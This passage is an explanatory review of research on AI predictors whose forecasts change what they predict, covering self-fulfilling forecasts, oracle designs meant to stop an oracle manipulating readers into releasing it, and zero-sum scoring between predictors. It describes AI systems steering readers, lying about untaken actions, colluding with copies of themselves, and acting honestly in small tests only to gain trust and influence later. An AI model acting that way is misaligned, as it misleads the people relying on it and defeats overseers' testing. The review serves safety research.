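Defecting always adds half a point to the present round's score but takes a point off the next round's. A program that always defects therefore scores −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues wanted programs that optimized only for the present round's score, so a program passed if it defected.

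Ordinary learning programs almost always passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which regularly replaced the worst 20% of the programs with copies of the best. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement. The selection favoured programs that had made their own future rounds easier, even though the scoring and the task were unchanged and each program still learned only from the present round.

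A program could also fail without any such selection. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, settled into cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. During a long stretch of defecting, most defections follow another defection and earn −0.5, while during a long stretch of cooperating, most cooperative moves follow another and earn 0. The program's estimates don't account for its previous move, so cooperating can look at least as good as defecting.

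To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved the programs between copies of the environment after every step, so the benefit of one program's sacrifice went to the next program to arrive. This reduced failures in both tests almost to the normal level, except that small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work well in their third experiment, a simulated news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and drove away some types of user faster. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can make them worse but doesn't show how strong they are on a real site.

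These experiments were safe because every user was simulated, and the programs were tiny even by 2020 standards. They showed that changing the training method can bring out an incentive already in the scoring rule. Hudson later produced steering with ordinary gradient training by including the forecasts' effects in the calculation.

Research on predictions that change their data has grown quickly since then. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can often reach a stable model by retraining, without knowing in advance how the data will respond. To find the model that scores best, however, the developer must know how the data would respond to every possible model. If the developer can simulate that response accurately, no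 real person needs to be involved. But someone must first have learned the response, usually by releasing models and observing what happens.

### Training a model on stories about AI

Language models train on a great deal of text about AI systems, much of it about systems that deceive people or seize power. If a model learns from this text how an AI assistant is supposed to behave, warnings about AI could help cause the behavior they describe. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI.

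The researchers trained one version of the model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text in which about 1% was invented documents about AI systems in dangerous situations, behaving badly for one version and well for the other. Each version then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between a good and a bad action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers had written matching invented documents for only some of the questions.

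| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad stories cause harm is weak. They raised the share of bad choices only from 45% to 51%, and both figures are close to the 50% expected from random choice. They didn't raise it at all on questions without matching documents. Good stories had a much larger effect, which carried over to those questions and can't be the result of guessing. The model trained on little text about AI also did better than the ordinary one, although the filter removed neutral discussion along with the warnings.

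The models then went through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad stories now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, adding the bad stories near the end of the first stage could leave a model worse even after the further training.

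The researchers could train most versions only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Their models only chose between written answers and could not carry out any of the actions, which kept the experiment safe. The researchers released the invented documents, including those about AI behaving badly, and the most lasting risk may be that other developers train on them by accident.

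Baines, Bostock and colleagues later tested the general method in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) and found its effects easy to undo. They trained models of up to about 110 billion parameters to assign trading ships in a fictional world. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 cases in which both aims led to the same choice of ship.

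When the aims later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the practice cases (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite aim. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. But when asked in conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

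Baines and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with stories about AI misconduct, and the two results are compatible. Only a small part of Tice and colleagues' further training was about safety, and that part focused on toxic language and misuse by users, not on deceiving developers or seeking power. Background reading may therefore shape behaviour that later training doesn't address, but lose its influence where later training includes even a few relevant examples. If so, developers can correct a self-fulfilling story about AI in the situations they think to test, but may not notice it elsewhere. Correction also seems to generalise poorly. When Baines and colleagues gave examples of only five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter.

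### From small tests to a trusted predictor

Trust is the most obvious difference between these experiments and a forecast that millions rely on. Biggs describes an operation for chest pain that at first relieved many patients. Sham operations later showed that the surgery itself did nothing, but the sham operations relieved less pain than the original ones by enthusiastic surgeons had. He also expects that people would follow a national number-one hit far more readily than a song merely popular on an experimental website. Both examples suggest that small experiments underestimate what a trusted predictor can do, although neither shows by how much.

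The number of readers also matters, because some failures happen only when many people respond to a forecast. Consider the bank that owes its depositors 90 and holds 20 in cash, and suppose that depositors have equal savings and 30% of those who read an alarming forecast withdraw their money. If an experimenter shows the forecast to one depositor in 100, they withdraw 0.27, which the bank can easily pay. If a newspaper prints it for everybody, they withdraw 27, and the cash runs out. The small trial correctly measured how readers respond, but it caused no failure to learn from. An experimenter who knew the bank's accounts could scale up the result and foresee the danger, but not the further withdrawals by people who see the queue.

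The search experiment avoids this difficulty because one person's click doesn't prompt another's, so its results should carry over fairly well to more users of the same type, at least in the short run. People in the music market could influence one another, but nothing in it collapsed after crossing a threshold.

None of the experiments on people involved a predictor that chose its message for its effect. Salganik and Watts inverted a popularity chart, Rosenthal and Jacobson drew names at random, and the browser extension shuffled results without regard to who was searching. A predictor that modelled its readers well could pick the message most likely to influence them and avoid messages that would make them suspicious, such as an implausible list of talented children. Its readers would have much less insight into how it chose. We therefore can't infer much about the effect of the most influential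 message from the average effect of a random one.

The simulated news site gives a reason not to extrapolate from weak predictors to stronger ones. Population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did when the recommenders' accuracy was low, but more once accuracy passed about 60%. A test on only weak recommenders would have suggested that population-based training was safer.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger has raised a similar concern about language models. Today's models may compare themselves with ordinary AI assistants, but future ones may start to see themselves as superhuman AI, about which people have written much darker stories. The models in Tice and colleagues' experiment were too weak to have any reason to see themselves that way, so their answers can't show how a model that did would behave.

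## Ways of asking that cut the path from prediction to outcome

A capable predictor may be better than any experimenter at finding the message that would influence its readers. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to ask questions so that a predictor can't improve its score by influencing readers. They hide some of the answers, restrict the predictor to a short list of answers, ask about each possible action separately, or score predictors against each other.

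### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from a deliberately pessimistic assumption: an oracle can affect the world only through its answers, but at least one possible answer would get people to release the oracle, which would then collect the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-seeking oracle would give that answer, but the paper's counterfactual oracle has no reason to.

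Whenever people ask it a question, a random draw determines whether they will see the answer. Usually they do, but the operators first shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. On a few occasions, the draw hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the event and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. In symbols, the reward is

R = I · S(F, o),

where F is the quantity to be predicted, o is the answer, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

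The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The response function is then flat, so the best report is the value of F we would expect if the answer stayed hidden. The oracle gains nothing by tricking readers, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world. People act on the answer in the actual world, but the reward is based on the other copy, where nobody reads it.

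The disadvantage is that the answer describes what happens if nobody reads it. In Armstrong's simulation, the oracle correctly predicted an average outcome of 1 for cases where its answer was hidden, but announcing 1 raised the average to 2.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones. An investor who knew the formula could multiply each public forecast by 1.3 to get the actual profit, but knowing only that forecasts had some effect would not be enough to make this correction.

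In the bank-run example, suppose the chance of a run is 30% if nobody reads a forecast. The counterfactual oracle reports 30%, and publishing that figure lowers the chance to 24.6%. If the chance without a forecast is 70%, publishing 70% raises it to 71.8%. The oracle has no incentive to cause a panic, but its answer still affects the depositors. It also won't give the 10% forecast that would calm them.

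People who want warnings need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants self-defeating predictions. For example, a forecast that a dam will break is useful even though engineers who read it will repair the dam. The paper also describes a variant in which the answers are hidden only in the world model that the machine uses for planning. Users would always get an answer, but they would depend on the machine's model of a situation that never occurs.

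In the original design, whether a question is worth asking depends on what happens when the answer is hidden. Doctors who ask whether a treatment will work get a useful answer only if they would give the treatment and record the results when the answer is hidden. The automatic scoring system must also be secure, because it still receives the hidden answer. In a 2019 post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles. One entrant proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on a research forum, with a machine learning model judging how closely the answer resembled the real posts. The entrant acknowledged that the oracle might write text to fool that model.

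Within these limits, people can ask detailed questions, such as which result is most likely and how likely it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a scoring rule that gives an honest forecaster a higher expected score for a more probable event, so the oracle does best by naming the most probable result. Such a rule gives a forecaster an incentive to make the event happen when readers see the forecast, but here the answer is hidden and can't affect the outcome.

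Training is slow, however. If operators hide a tenth of the answers, the oracle learns only from that tenth, and somebody wanted each of those answers and did not get it. Rubi and Johannes also point out that this differs from training on historical records. The oracle learns to predict a world in which people expected an answer and did not receive it, which may differ from a world in which they never asked.

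### How the influence leaks back

People who want an answer and don't get one will probably ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world where people had read the second one's answer. We can calculate how much this matters with Armstrong's response function.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that any answer is hidden, and people may ask a second oracle once if the first answer is hidden. If the second answer is hidden too, they give up, so the second oracle predicts 1, as before. If the first answer is hidden, people have a 90% chance of seeing this 1, which makes the average outcome 2, and a 10% chance of seeing nothing, which makes it 1. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. The table continues the calculation for more repeats, assuming that each oracle's prediction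 accounts for how many remain.

| Times people may ask again | Best answer to the first question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| Many | About 4 |

The number 4 is a fixed point of the response function, and Armstrong's influence-blind oracle usually ended there too. If people always keep asking until they see an answer, hiding the first one achieves almost nothing. Rubi and Johannes add that the second question can be worded differently. An investor who is refused a forecast of whether a bank will fail might ask whether to withdraw a deposit from it, and the answer would reveal much the same information.

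Self-fulfilling predictions can also arise without anyone asking twice if several organisations have their own oracles. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, OpenAI and DeepMind both ask counterfactual oracles about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if its own answer is hidden, but people may still see the other's answer. If one oracle gives an answer that isn't a fixed point, the other has an incentive to correct it, and the first then has an incentive to correct the correction. In the bank example, two newspapers that each forecast a 90% chance of a run could both be accurate when their own forecast is hidden, because depositors would still read 90% in the other newspaper.

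Rubi and Johannes conclude that only fixed points can be stable here. That is true if both oracles give the same answer, but the epidemic example shows that they may not. Suppose one oracle predicts many cases with certainty and the other predicts few. If the first answer is hidden, the authorities read only the second, do nothing, and many cases follow. If the second is hidden, they read only the first, impose distancing, and few cases follow. Each oracle is right whenever it is scored, although neither answer is a fixed point. When both answers are public, the authorities get contradictory forecasts from two oracles with perfect records.

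The owners could agree to use one random draw to hide all their answers at once. This would require competitors to cooperate, and a single influential forecaster outside the agreement could spoil it. Each oracle could instead predict a world in which no oracles can exist. Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train for this, and such a world might be too different from ours for the predictions to help. They also suggest having the oracle predict as if a simple program with fixed answers had replaced it. The chain of predictions would then stop after one step, as long as the oracle doesn't influence the choice of program.

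A stranger difficulty came up in the discussion under *Contest*. One entrant proposed that if the answer was hidden, the user would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past self. The oracle would have to predict this message. The entrant then noticed that if a hostile AI took power during that week, it could write the message instead, and an accurate oracle would deliver it to the present. With oracles that look further ahead, or a chain of overlapping predictions, the message could come from decades in the future.

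Another participant replied that the hostile AI would have to spend effort in its own world to gain power in a different one, where people had read the answer. The participants also found a way to break the chains, which was that whenever an answer from an oracle that predicts n days ahead is hidden, nobody uses oracles for the next n days. A message from within those n days could still get through. The scenario is speculative, but it shows that an oracle with no motive to manipulate its readers may still accurately reproduce a message from someone who has one.

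### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always see. It must choose from a short list of answers, and people make sure in advance that none of them is dangerous. The simplest list is "yes" and "no", and neither word is likely to persuade anyone to release a machine. For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. In Armstrong's simulation, a list of 11 numbers happened to exclude the answer that let the oracle cheat, while a list of 101 included it.

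For example, investors might ask which of n companies will have the best share performance over the next week. If the company that the oracle names finishes in place r, the oracle's reward is

(n − r)/(n − 1),

which is 1 for first place and 0 for last. But investors may buy the shares of the company that the oracle names and push up the price. A short list rules out elaborate manipulation, but not self-fulfilling answers.

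Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, where the answer with the highest expected reward if the oracle outputs nothing still has the highest expected reward when people read the oracle's answer. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely result likely just by predicting it.

The bank-run example fails this test even with only two possible answers. Suppose a newspaper may print only "run" or "no run", depositors treat these as forecasts of 100% and 0%, and the oracle that chooses between them gets one point for being right. If the newspaper prints nothing, the chance of a run is 30%, so "no run" is the better answer. But "no run" is right 91.9% of the time when printed, and "run" is right 94.6% of the time, so the oracle will choose "run". Neither answer looks dangerous as text, and the harm comes entirely from how depositors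 react. To judge whether a list of allowed answers is safe, people need to know how readers will respond to each one, which they often don't know.

The low-bandwidth design works better for some questions that have no obviously right answer. Suppose a funder wants to know which of a million research projects to support. The funder can pay for the project the oracle names and another chosen at random, compare them after a year, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The comparison can be subjective, so nobody needs to define success beforehand. A counterfactual oracle can answer a similar question if the funder promises to support two random projects whenever the answer is hidden. In the low-bandwidth version, however, the oracle can take a year of consequences into account, including how its choice might affect the people who judge it.

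Naming one project from a list of a million takes about 20 bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no answer, so the message is no longer very short. Suppose people think that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but they need to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half would be safe alone, but together they might form a dangerous message, and both oracles would gain if it led people to release them. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can check and score the first half before asking for the second. Splitting the answer provides no protection when neither half can be checked alone.

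Both designs also require oracles that optimize only for the question they are answering. A low-bandwidth oracle that also optimized for later questions could spread a harmful message over several answers. A counterfactual oracle that did so could distort the answers people read so that it gets easier questions later, including questions whose answers will be hidden.

### Asking about each action separately

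Many forecasts change events because someone acts on them. A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each action that person might take, so the choice of action does not make the forecast wrong.

In the epidemic example from Boeken and colleagues, no single forecast could be correct. If the forecaster instead makes a separate forecast for each policy, the correct forecasts are a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The authorities then impose distancing, few cases follow, and both forecasts remain correct.

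For this to work, the action must carry the forecast's whole effect. Once the action is known, learning which forecast was published must make no further difference to the probability of the outcome. In symbols, with Y for the outcome, A for the action and F for the forecast,

P(Y | A, F) = P(Y | A).

Boeken and colleagues prove that if you know only which of these things can influence which, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. If a diagram of the influences doesn't ensure that the condition holds, some situation that fits the diagram will have no correct forecast.

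The epidemic forecast would fail the condition if it frightened people into staying at home without being told to. The published 100% chance of many cases without distancing might then be wrong, even if the authorities did nothing. The forecast could also fail the condition if the authorities had private hospital figures. If they imposed distancing despite a reassuring forecast, this would suggest their figures were especially bad, so the outcome to expect after their decision would depend on the forecast.

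A conditional forecast can also fulfil itself if it describes the actions too coarsely. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without specifying a dish. If the forecaster predicts a poor meal at one restaurant, the diner might order something cheap there, which makes the prediction come true. Similarly, in the bank example, a forecaster could give the chance of a run with and without a loan from the central bank, but the depositors would read both numbers and react to them directly. Conditional forecasts are therefore most useful when one person makes the decision and nobody else responds to the forecast.

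### Lying about the road not taken

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, an expert may score better by reporting a different one. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a decision-maker who asks an expert for the chance of success under each action, then takes the action with the highest chance. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives the expert the right incentives. A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the names of success and failure doesn't change the scores.

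In their example, the true chance of a good outcome is 0.5 with the first action and 0.25 with the second. The expert receives the logarithmic score for the forecast about the action that is taken. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

The expert can do better by reporting 0.2 for the first action and giving the true 0.25 for the second. The decision-maker then takes the second action, and the expected score rises to

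0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie has halved the chance of a good outcome. Checking the expert's record won't reveal the lie, because the forecast for the second action was correct and nobody took the first action.

Changing to another symmetric rule doesn't help in this example. Under any symmetric rule, an honest forecaster's expected score G is the same for a true chance of q as for 1 − q. Since G is strictly convex, it is lowest at q = 0.5. The expert always expects a higher score on an action with a 25% chance of success than on one with a 50% chance, because the failure of the worse action is easier to predict.

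Hudson describes a hospital where the same lie would lead to more deaths. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would reduce to 20%. The hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. With a single forecast, the highest-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the care. With separate forecasts, an honest predictor would report 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The hospital would then give the care, and the 20% forecast would have an expected quadratic score of 0.68. If the predictor instead reports 95% with extra care, the hospital withholds the care, and the accurate 90% forecast has an expected score of 0.82.

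One way to remove the incentive is to give every action some chance of being chosen. Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues found that this is necessary for strict honesty about all the actions. The decision-maker also divides the score by the probability of the action that was taken. The forecast for an action with a 1% chance then counts 100 times as much when that action is taken, so on average each forecast counts equally, whichever action the decision-maker prefers.

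In the two-action example, an honest expert now expects a total of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. Reporting 0.2 for the first action changes that action's part of the total from −0.693 to −0.916, so the expert loses 0.223 by lying instead of gaining 0.131.

Randomising does little harm here. If the decision-maker takes the worse action once in 100 times, the overall chance of a good outcome falls from 50% to 49.75%. But in the epidemic, the authorities would have to accept a 1% chance of letting the disease spread, and the hospital would have to refuse care to some patients who need it. They could reduce the probability to one in a million, but then only about one decision in a million would test the forecast. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a terrible action, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

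Another way is to pay the expert for good results. Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric rule with the right incentives. A simple rule of this kind pays 2p − p² if the outcome is good and −p² if it is bad, where p is the forecast for the chosen action. If the true probability of a good outcome is q, the expected payment is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q, where it equals q². In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest expert now expects to earn 0.25, while one who steers the decision-maker to the second action can expect at most 0.0625.

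Boeken and colleagues describe a version that works with more than two outcomes. The expert receives whatever the result is worth to the decision-maker, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions, so that the expert can never earn more by giving up a better action for one whose outcome is easier to forecast. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the two actions in the example differ by 0.25, and a bonus of at most 0.2 would be safe.

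This requires the decision-maker to say how good every possible outcome is. A hospital that cares only about survival might manage it, but a government would find it much harder. Hudson points out that the method can also fail if an outcome changes what the decision-maker values or their ability to report it. Chen and colleagues suggest asking a single expert to recommend an action, and prove that this can identify the best one for many types of preference. But a recommendation contains less information than a set of probabilities, and the decision-maker may need the probabilities for other purposes.

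### Making predictors compete

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule and adds a second predictor. Each predictor forecasts the outcome of every action, and its reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. If there are n predictors, p₁ to pₙ are their forecasts for the action taken, and q is the true probability, predictor i expects

s(pᵢ, q) − [the sum of s(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors]/(n − 1),

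where s is an ordinary strictly proper score. The rewards always add up to zero. Making the outcome easier to predict helps all the honest predictors equally, so none of them gains on the others.

Hudson combines this with an optimistic decision rule, under which the decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. In Othman and Sandholm's example, two honest predictors each earn zero. The table shows what happens if they lie.

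| What the predictors report | Action taken | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| One reports 0.2 for the first action, and everything else is honest | The first | The honest predictor gains 0.223, and the liar loses it |
| Both report 0.2 for the first action | The second | Nobody, but either could gain 0.223 by reporting 0.5 |
| Both report 0.6 for the second action | The second | Nobody, but either could gain about 0.25 by reporting 0.25 |

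If even one predictor honestly forecasts 0.5 for the better action, the decision-maker takes it, which exposes any predictor that understated its chances. If both predictors have exaggerated the second action's chances, one can switch to an honest forecast without changing the decision, and will then outscore the other. Hudson proves in general that, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and every predictor forecasts it honestly. Hudson also proves that no other type of symmetric scoring rule can do this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

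Othman and Sandholm had found that competition alone does not ensure honest forecasts, because when experts trade in a market and the decision-maker acts on the final prices, a trader can always gain by exaggerating. Hudson's rule instead compares complete forecasts with each other after the outcome is known.

A decision-maker can divide the actions into two groups, ask which group contains the best action, and repeat this with that group, rather than asking about every action at once. This finds the best of 1,000 actions in about 10 comparisons. They can also ask a predictor which action they will eventually take, then compare that action with all the others together. Hudson proves that the predictors still have an incentive to be honest under both methods.

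The incentive to forecast honestly is weaker for actions the decision-maker doesn't take. A predictor isn't penalized for being somewhat wrong about them, although a very wrong forecast gives a rival a reason to get that action chosen. The decision-maker can get strictly honest forecasts for more actions by again choosing at random, this time only among actions they find acceptable, so the hospital would never have to refuse care just to keep the predictors honest.

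The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, it may gain by steering the decision-maker towards an action whose chances the other has wrong. Suppose, in the same example, that the decision-maker averages two forecasts, which Hudson shows is also safe when both predictors know the truth. One predictor wrongly believes that the second action has a 0.6 chance of success, and the other knows that it is 0.25, so the average is 0.425. If the better-informed predictor honestly reports 0.5 for the first action, as the other does, the decision-maker takes that action and both earn zero. If it reports 0.3 instead, the average for the first action falls to 0.4, the decision-maker takes the second, and the better-informed predictor gains about 0.25. As in the original problem, it lies about the action not taken, but here it gains from the other's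 error.

The optimistic rule fails here too, because the decision-maker would believe the mistaken 0.6 and take the second action even if the better-informed predictor were completely honest. Hudson lists unequal knowledge as a problem for further work and suggests it matters less if both predictors are parts of the same model.

But using the same model makes the predictors more likely to cooperate. Two predictors that always give the same answer score zero whether it is true or false, so lying together doesn't lower their scores. The proofs assume that each predictor takes any chance to beat the other. Copies of one model might not do so if each predicts that the other will make the same choice, or if both act to get easier questions later. Cooperation can also help the decision-maker. When forecasts from three or more predictors are averaged, one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh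 the others, but Hudson proves that honesty is restored if groups of predictors can cooperate to gain from a liar's mistakes.

In Hudson's experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, eight further variables described each situation, and a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. Hudson tested two forms of competition. In one, a model competed with a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off different parts of the model to produce two slightly different forecasts.

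A model can learn from competing with an identical copy, even though its reward is always zero, because training depends on how the reward would change if only the model's own forecast changed. A small change in the forecast affects the reward through the model's accuracy and through the user's choice of action. The second effect changes both scores equally and cancels out. The remaining training signal is almost the same as the one a stop-gradient provides, and the frozen-copy version did behave much like training with the influence removed.

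When Hudson trained models from the start, both forms of competition prevented steering. Accuracy improved across all eight actions, and the simulated user's benefits kept growing after those from the ordinary model had levelled off. For models that had already learned to steer, the version with two different forecasts worked best, although its advantage over the frozen-copy version could have been due to chance. The results changed little when Hudson used the quadratic score, averaged the forecasts, added more predictors or trained the models on historical data first.

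The competing forecasts in the experiment came from one model with one set of data, so the theory's assumptions nearly held. The results support the theory under those conditions, but the experiment did not test predictors with very different knowledge, or predictors that could recognise they were copies of each other. The table compares the designs.

| Design | What it prevents | What it still permits | What must be true for it to work |
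|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Gaining a reward by influencing readers | Answers that affect readers and are wrong about the world they live in | Hidden answers don't leak through repeated questions or other oracles, the scoring system is secure, and the oracle cares only about the present question |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Long or elaborate manipulative messages | Self-fulfilling answers from the list | Every answer is safe, both alone and combined with others, and the oracle cares only about the present question |
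| Conditional forecasts from one predictor | Situations with no correct forecast | Lies about actions that nobody then takes | The forecast affects the outcome only through the action |
| Conditional forecasts with random choice | Gaining a higher score by lying about any action | Harm from deliberately taking bad actions | The decision-maker sometimes takes every action and knows the probabilities |
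| Conditional forecasts with payment for good results | Gaining from a worse action because it is easier to predict | Wrong forecasts for actions that nobody takes | The decision-maker can say how good each outcome is |
| Conditional forecasts with zero-sum scoring | Gaining a higher score by making the outcome more predictable | Moderately wrong forecasts for actions that nobody takes | The predictors have the same knowledge, and each takes any chance to beat the others |

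## Deciding whether to run a test that could fail badly

Each of these designs works only under conditions that are hard to confirm by reasoning alone, for example, that hidden answers never leak or that readers won't react badly to any answer on a short list. A developer could check them by trying the design on real readers, but the trial may cause some of the harm that the developer hoped to rule out. That harm can outweigh the value of what the developer learns.

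### What a test is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new predictor has a 5% chance of being harmful, perhaps because it would steer its readers into a panic. Using it is worth 10 if it is sound and costs 1,000 if it is harmful, and leaving it unused is worth 0. Using it untested is then worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5,

so the developer should leave it alone, even though it is probably sound.

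A small test costs 10 if the predictor is harmful and nothing if it is sound. It reveals a harmful predictor's fault with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the developer tests first and uses the predictor only after a clean result, the expected value is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × (1 − d) × 1,000 = 50d − 41.

The first term is the benefit of a sound predictor, the second is the harm from the test, and the third is the harm from faults that the test misses. The total is positive only if d is above 0.82.

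| Chance that the test reveals a fault (d) | Chance that the predictor is harmful after a clean result | Value of testing, then using the predictor if the result is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | −16.0 |
| 0.82 | 0.94% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.52% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0% | 9.0 |

The predictor is worth using only if the chance that it is harmful is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. At d = 0.5, a clean result still leaves that chance at 2.6%, so the developer should reject the predictor whatever the result. Running the test would then cause an average loss of 0.5 without affecting the decision.

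If testing a harmful predictor causes a loss of c instead of 10, the test is worth running only if d exceeds 0.81 + c/1,000. More readers or more serious questions make a test more realistic, which usually raises both d and c. Once c reaches 190, even a perfect test is not worth running, and in a full-scale trial c would be 1,000, the same loss as the failure the trial is meant to prevent.

Repeating a small test helps less when the repeats miss a fault for the same reason, as they often do. If three tests each have an independent 50% chance of revealing the fault, and the developer stops at the first bad result, the whole plan is worth about 2.4. But if half of all harmful predictors look sound whenever the audience is small, no number of small tests will raise d above 0.5.

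The conclusion also depends on the initial 5% chance of harm. If that chance were only 0.5%, using the predictor untested would be worth 4.95, and the small test would be worth adding if it caught more than 1% of faults. People with different estimates of the initial chance can therefore disagree about whether the developer needs the test, even if they agree about how good it is.

### Why a small test may miss the fault

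With predictors, d may be low even if the developer runs the test well. One reason is that people react more strongly to a forecaster they trust, and they don't yet trust a new predictor much.

In the bank example, any forecast up to 20% leaves the chance of a run at 20%. Suppose each percentage point above that adds s points to the true chance, where s is larger if depositors trust the forecaster more. A predictor that maximises its quadratic score gets 0.68 for the honest forecast of 20%. Forecasting a certain run makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.8s and scores 1.6s − 0.6, which is higher than 0.68 only if s is above 0.8. No other forecast beats both of these, so the predictor is honest up to that threshold and then switches to forecasting a certain run. At s = 0.85, the switch raises the chance of a run from 20% to 88%.

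A developer who tested the predictor at s = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would see an honest forecast every time. The same rule produces honest forecasts when readers are sceptical and a panic when they are trusting, so the test results would involve no deception.

A test can also miss a tipping point if its forecasts stay too close to a calm equilibrium. In the bank-run example with a tipping point at 60%, forecasts of 5% and 15% produce true chances of about 8.5% and 12.5%. An experimenter who drew a straight line through these two results would conclude that a 90% forecast produces about a 42% chance of a run, when the true chance would be 90%.

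Higher forecasts would give some warning, because the tendency to return to calm weakens as the forecast approaches 60%. After a forecast of 50%, the true chance is 47.6%. But the experimenter would need to make that forecast at about 1,700 similar banks to distinguish the 2.4-point gap from zero at two standard errors, and about 800 of those banks would suffer runs.

A capable predictor may also behave differently when its answers can affect the event. If it can tell that too few people will read its test answers to affect the event, it has no reason to misreport during the test. A far-sighted predictor has another reason to answer honestly then, because a good record will bring it more trust and influence later. Rubi and Johannes hope that ordinary training will produce short-sighted predictors, but they say current methods can't guarantee or check this.

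Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a human example, quoted in the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, computer scientist Boaz Barak's 2025 post about their book. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see if he abuses his power. The townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and deny him the job, so if he behaves well, you learn little about what he will do when he commands an army.

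### Mistakes a learner cannot undo

A careful learning procedure might find out by trial and error which forecasts are safe. Researchers have proved many guarantees that a reinforcement learner will eventually do almost as well as the best policy, but nearly all of them assume that the learner can recover from any mistake.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In the first, action A earns one point every round, while action B leads to a trap, Kosoy's term for a state where the learner can never earn anything again. In the second, the effects are swapped. The learner doesn't know which world it is in and can find out only by trying an action that might lead to the trap.

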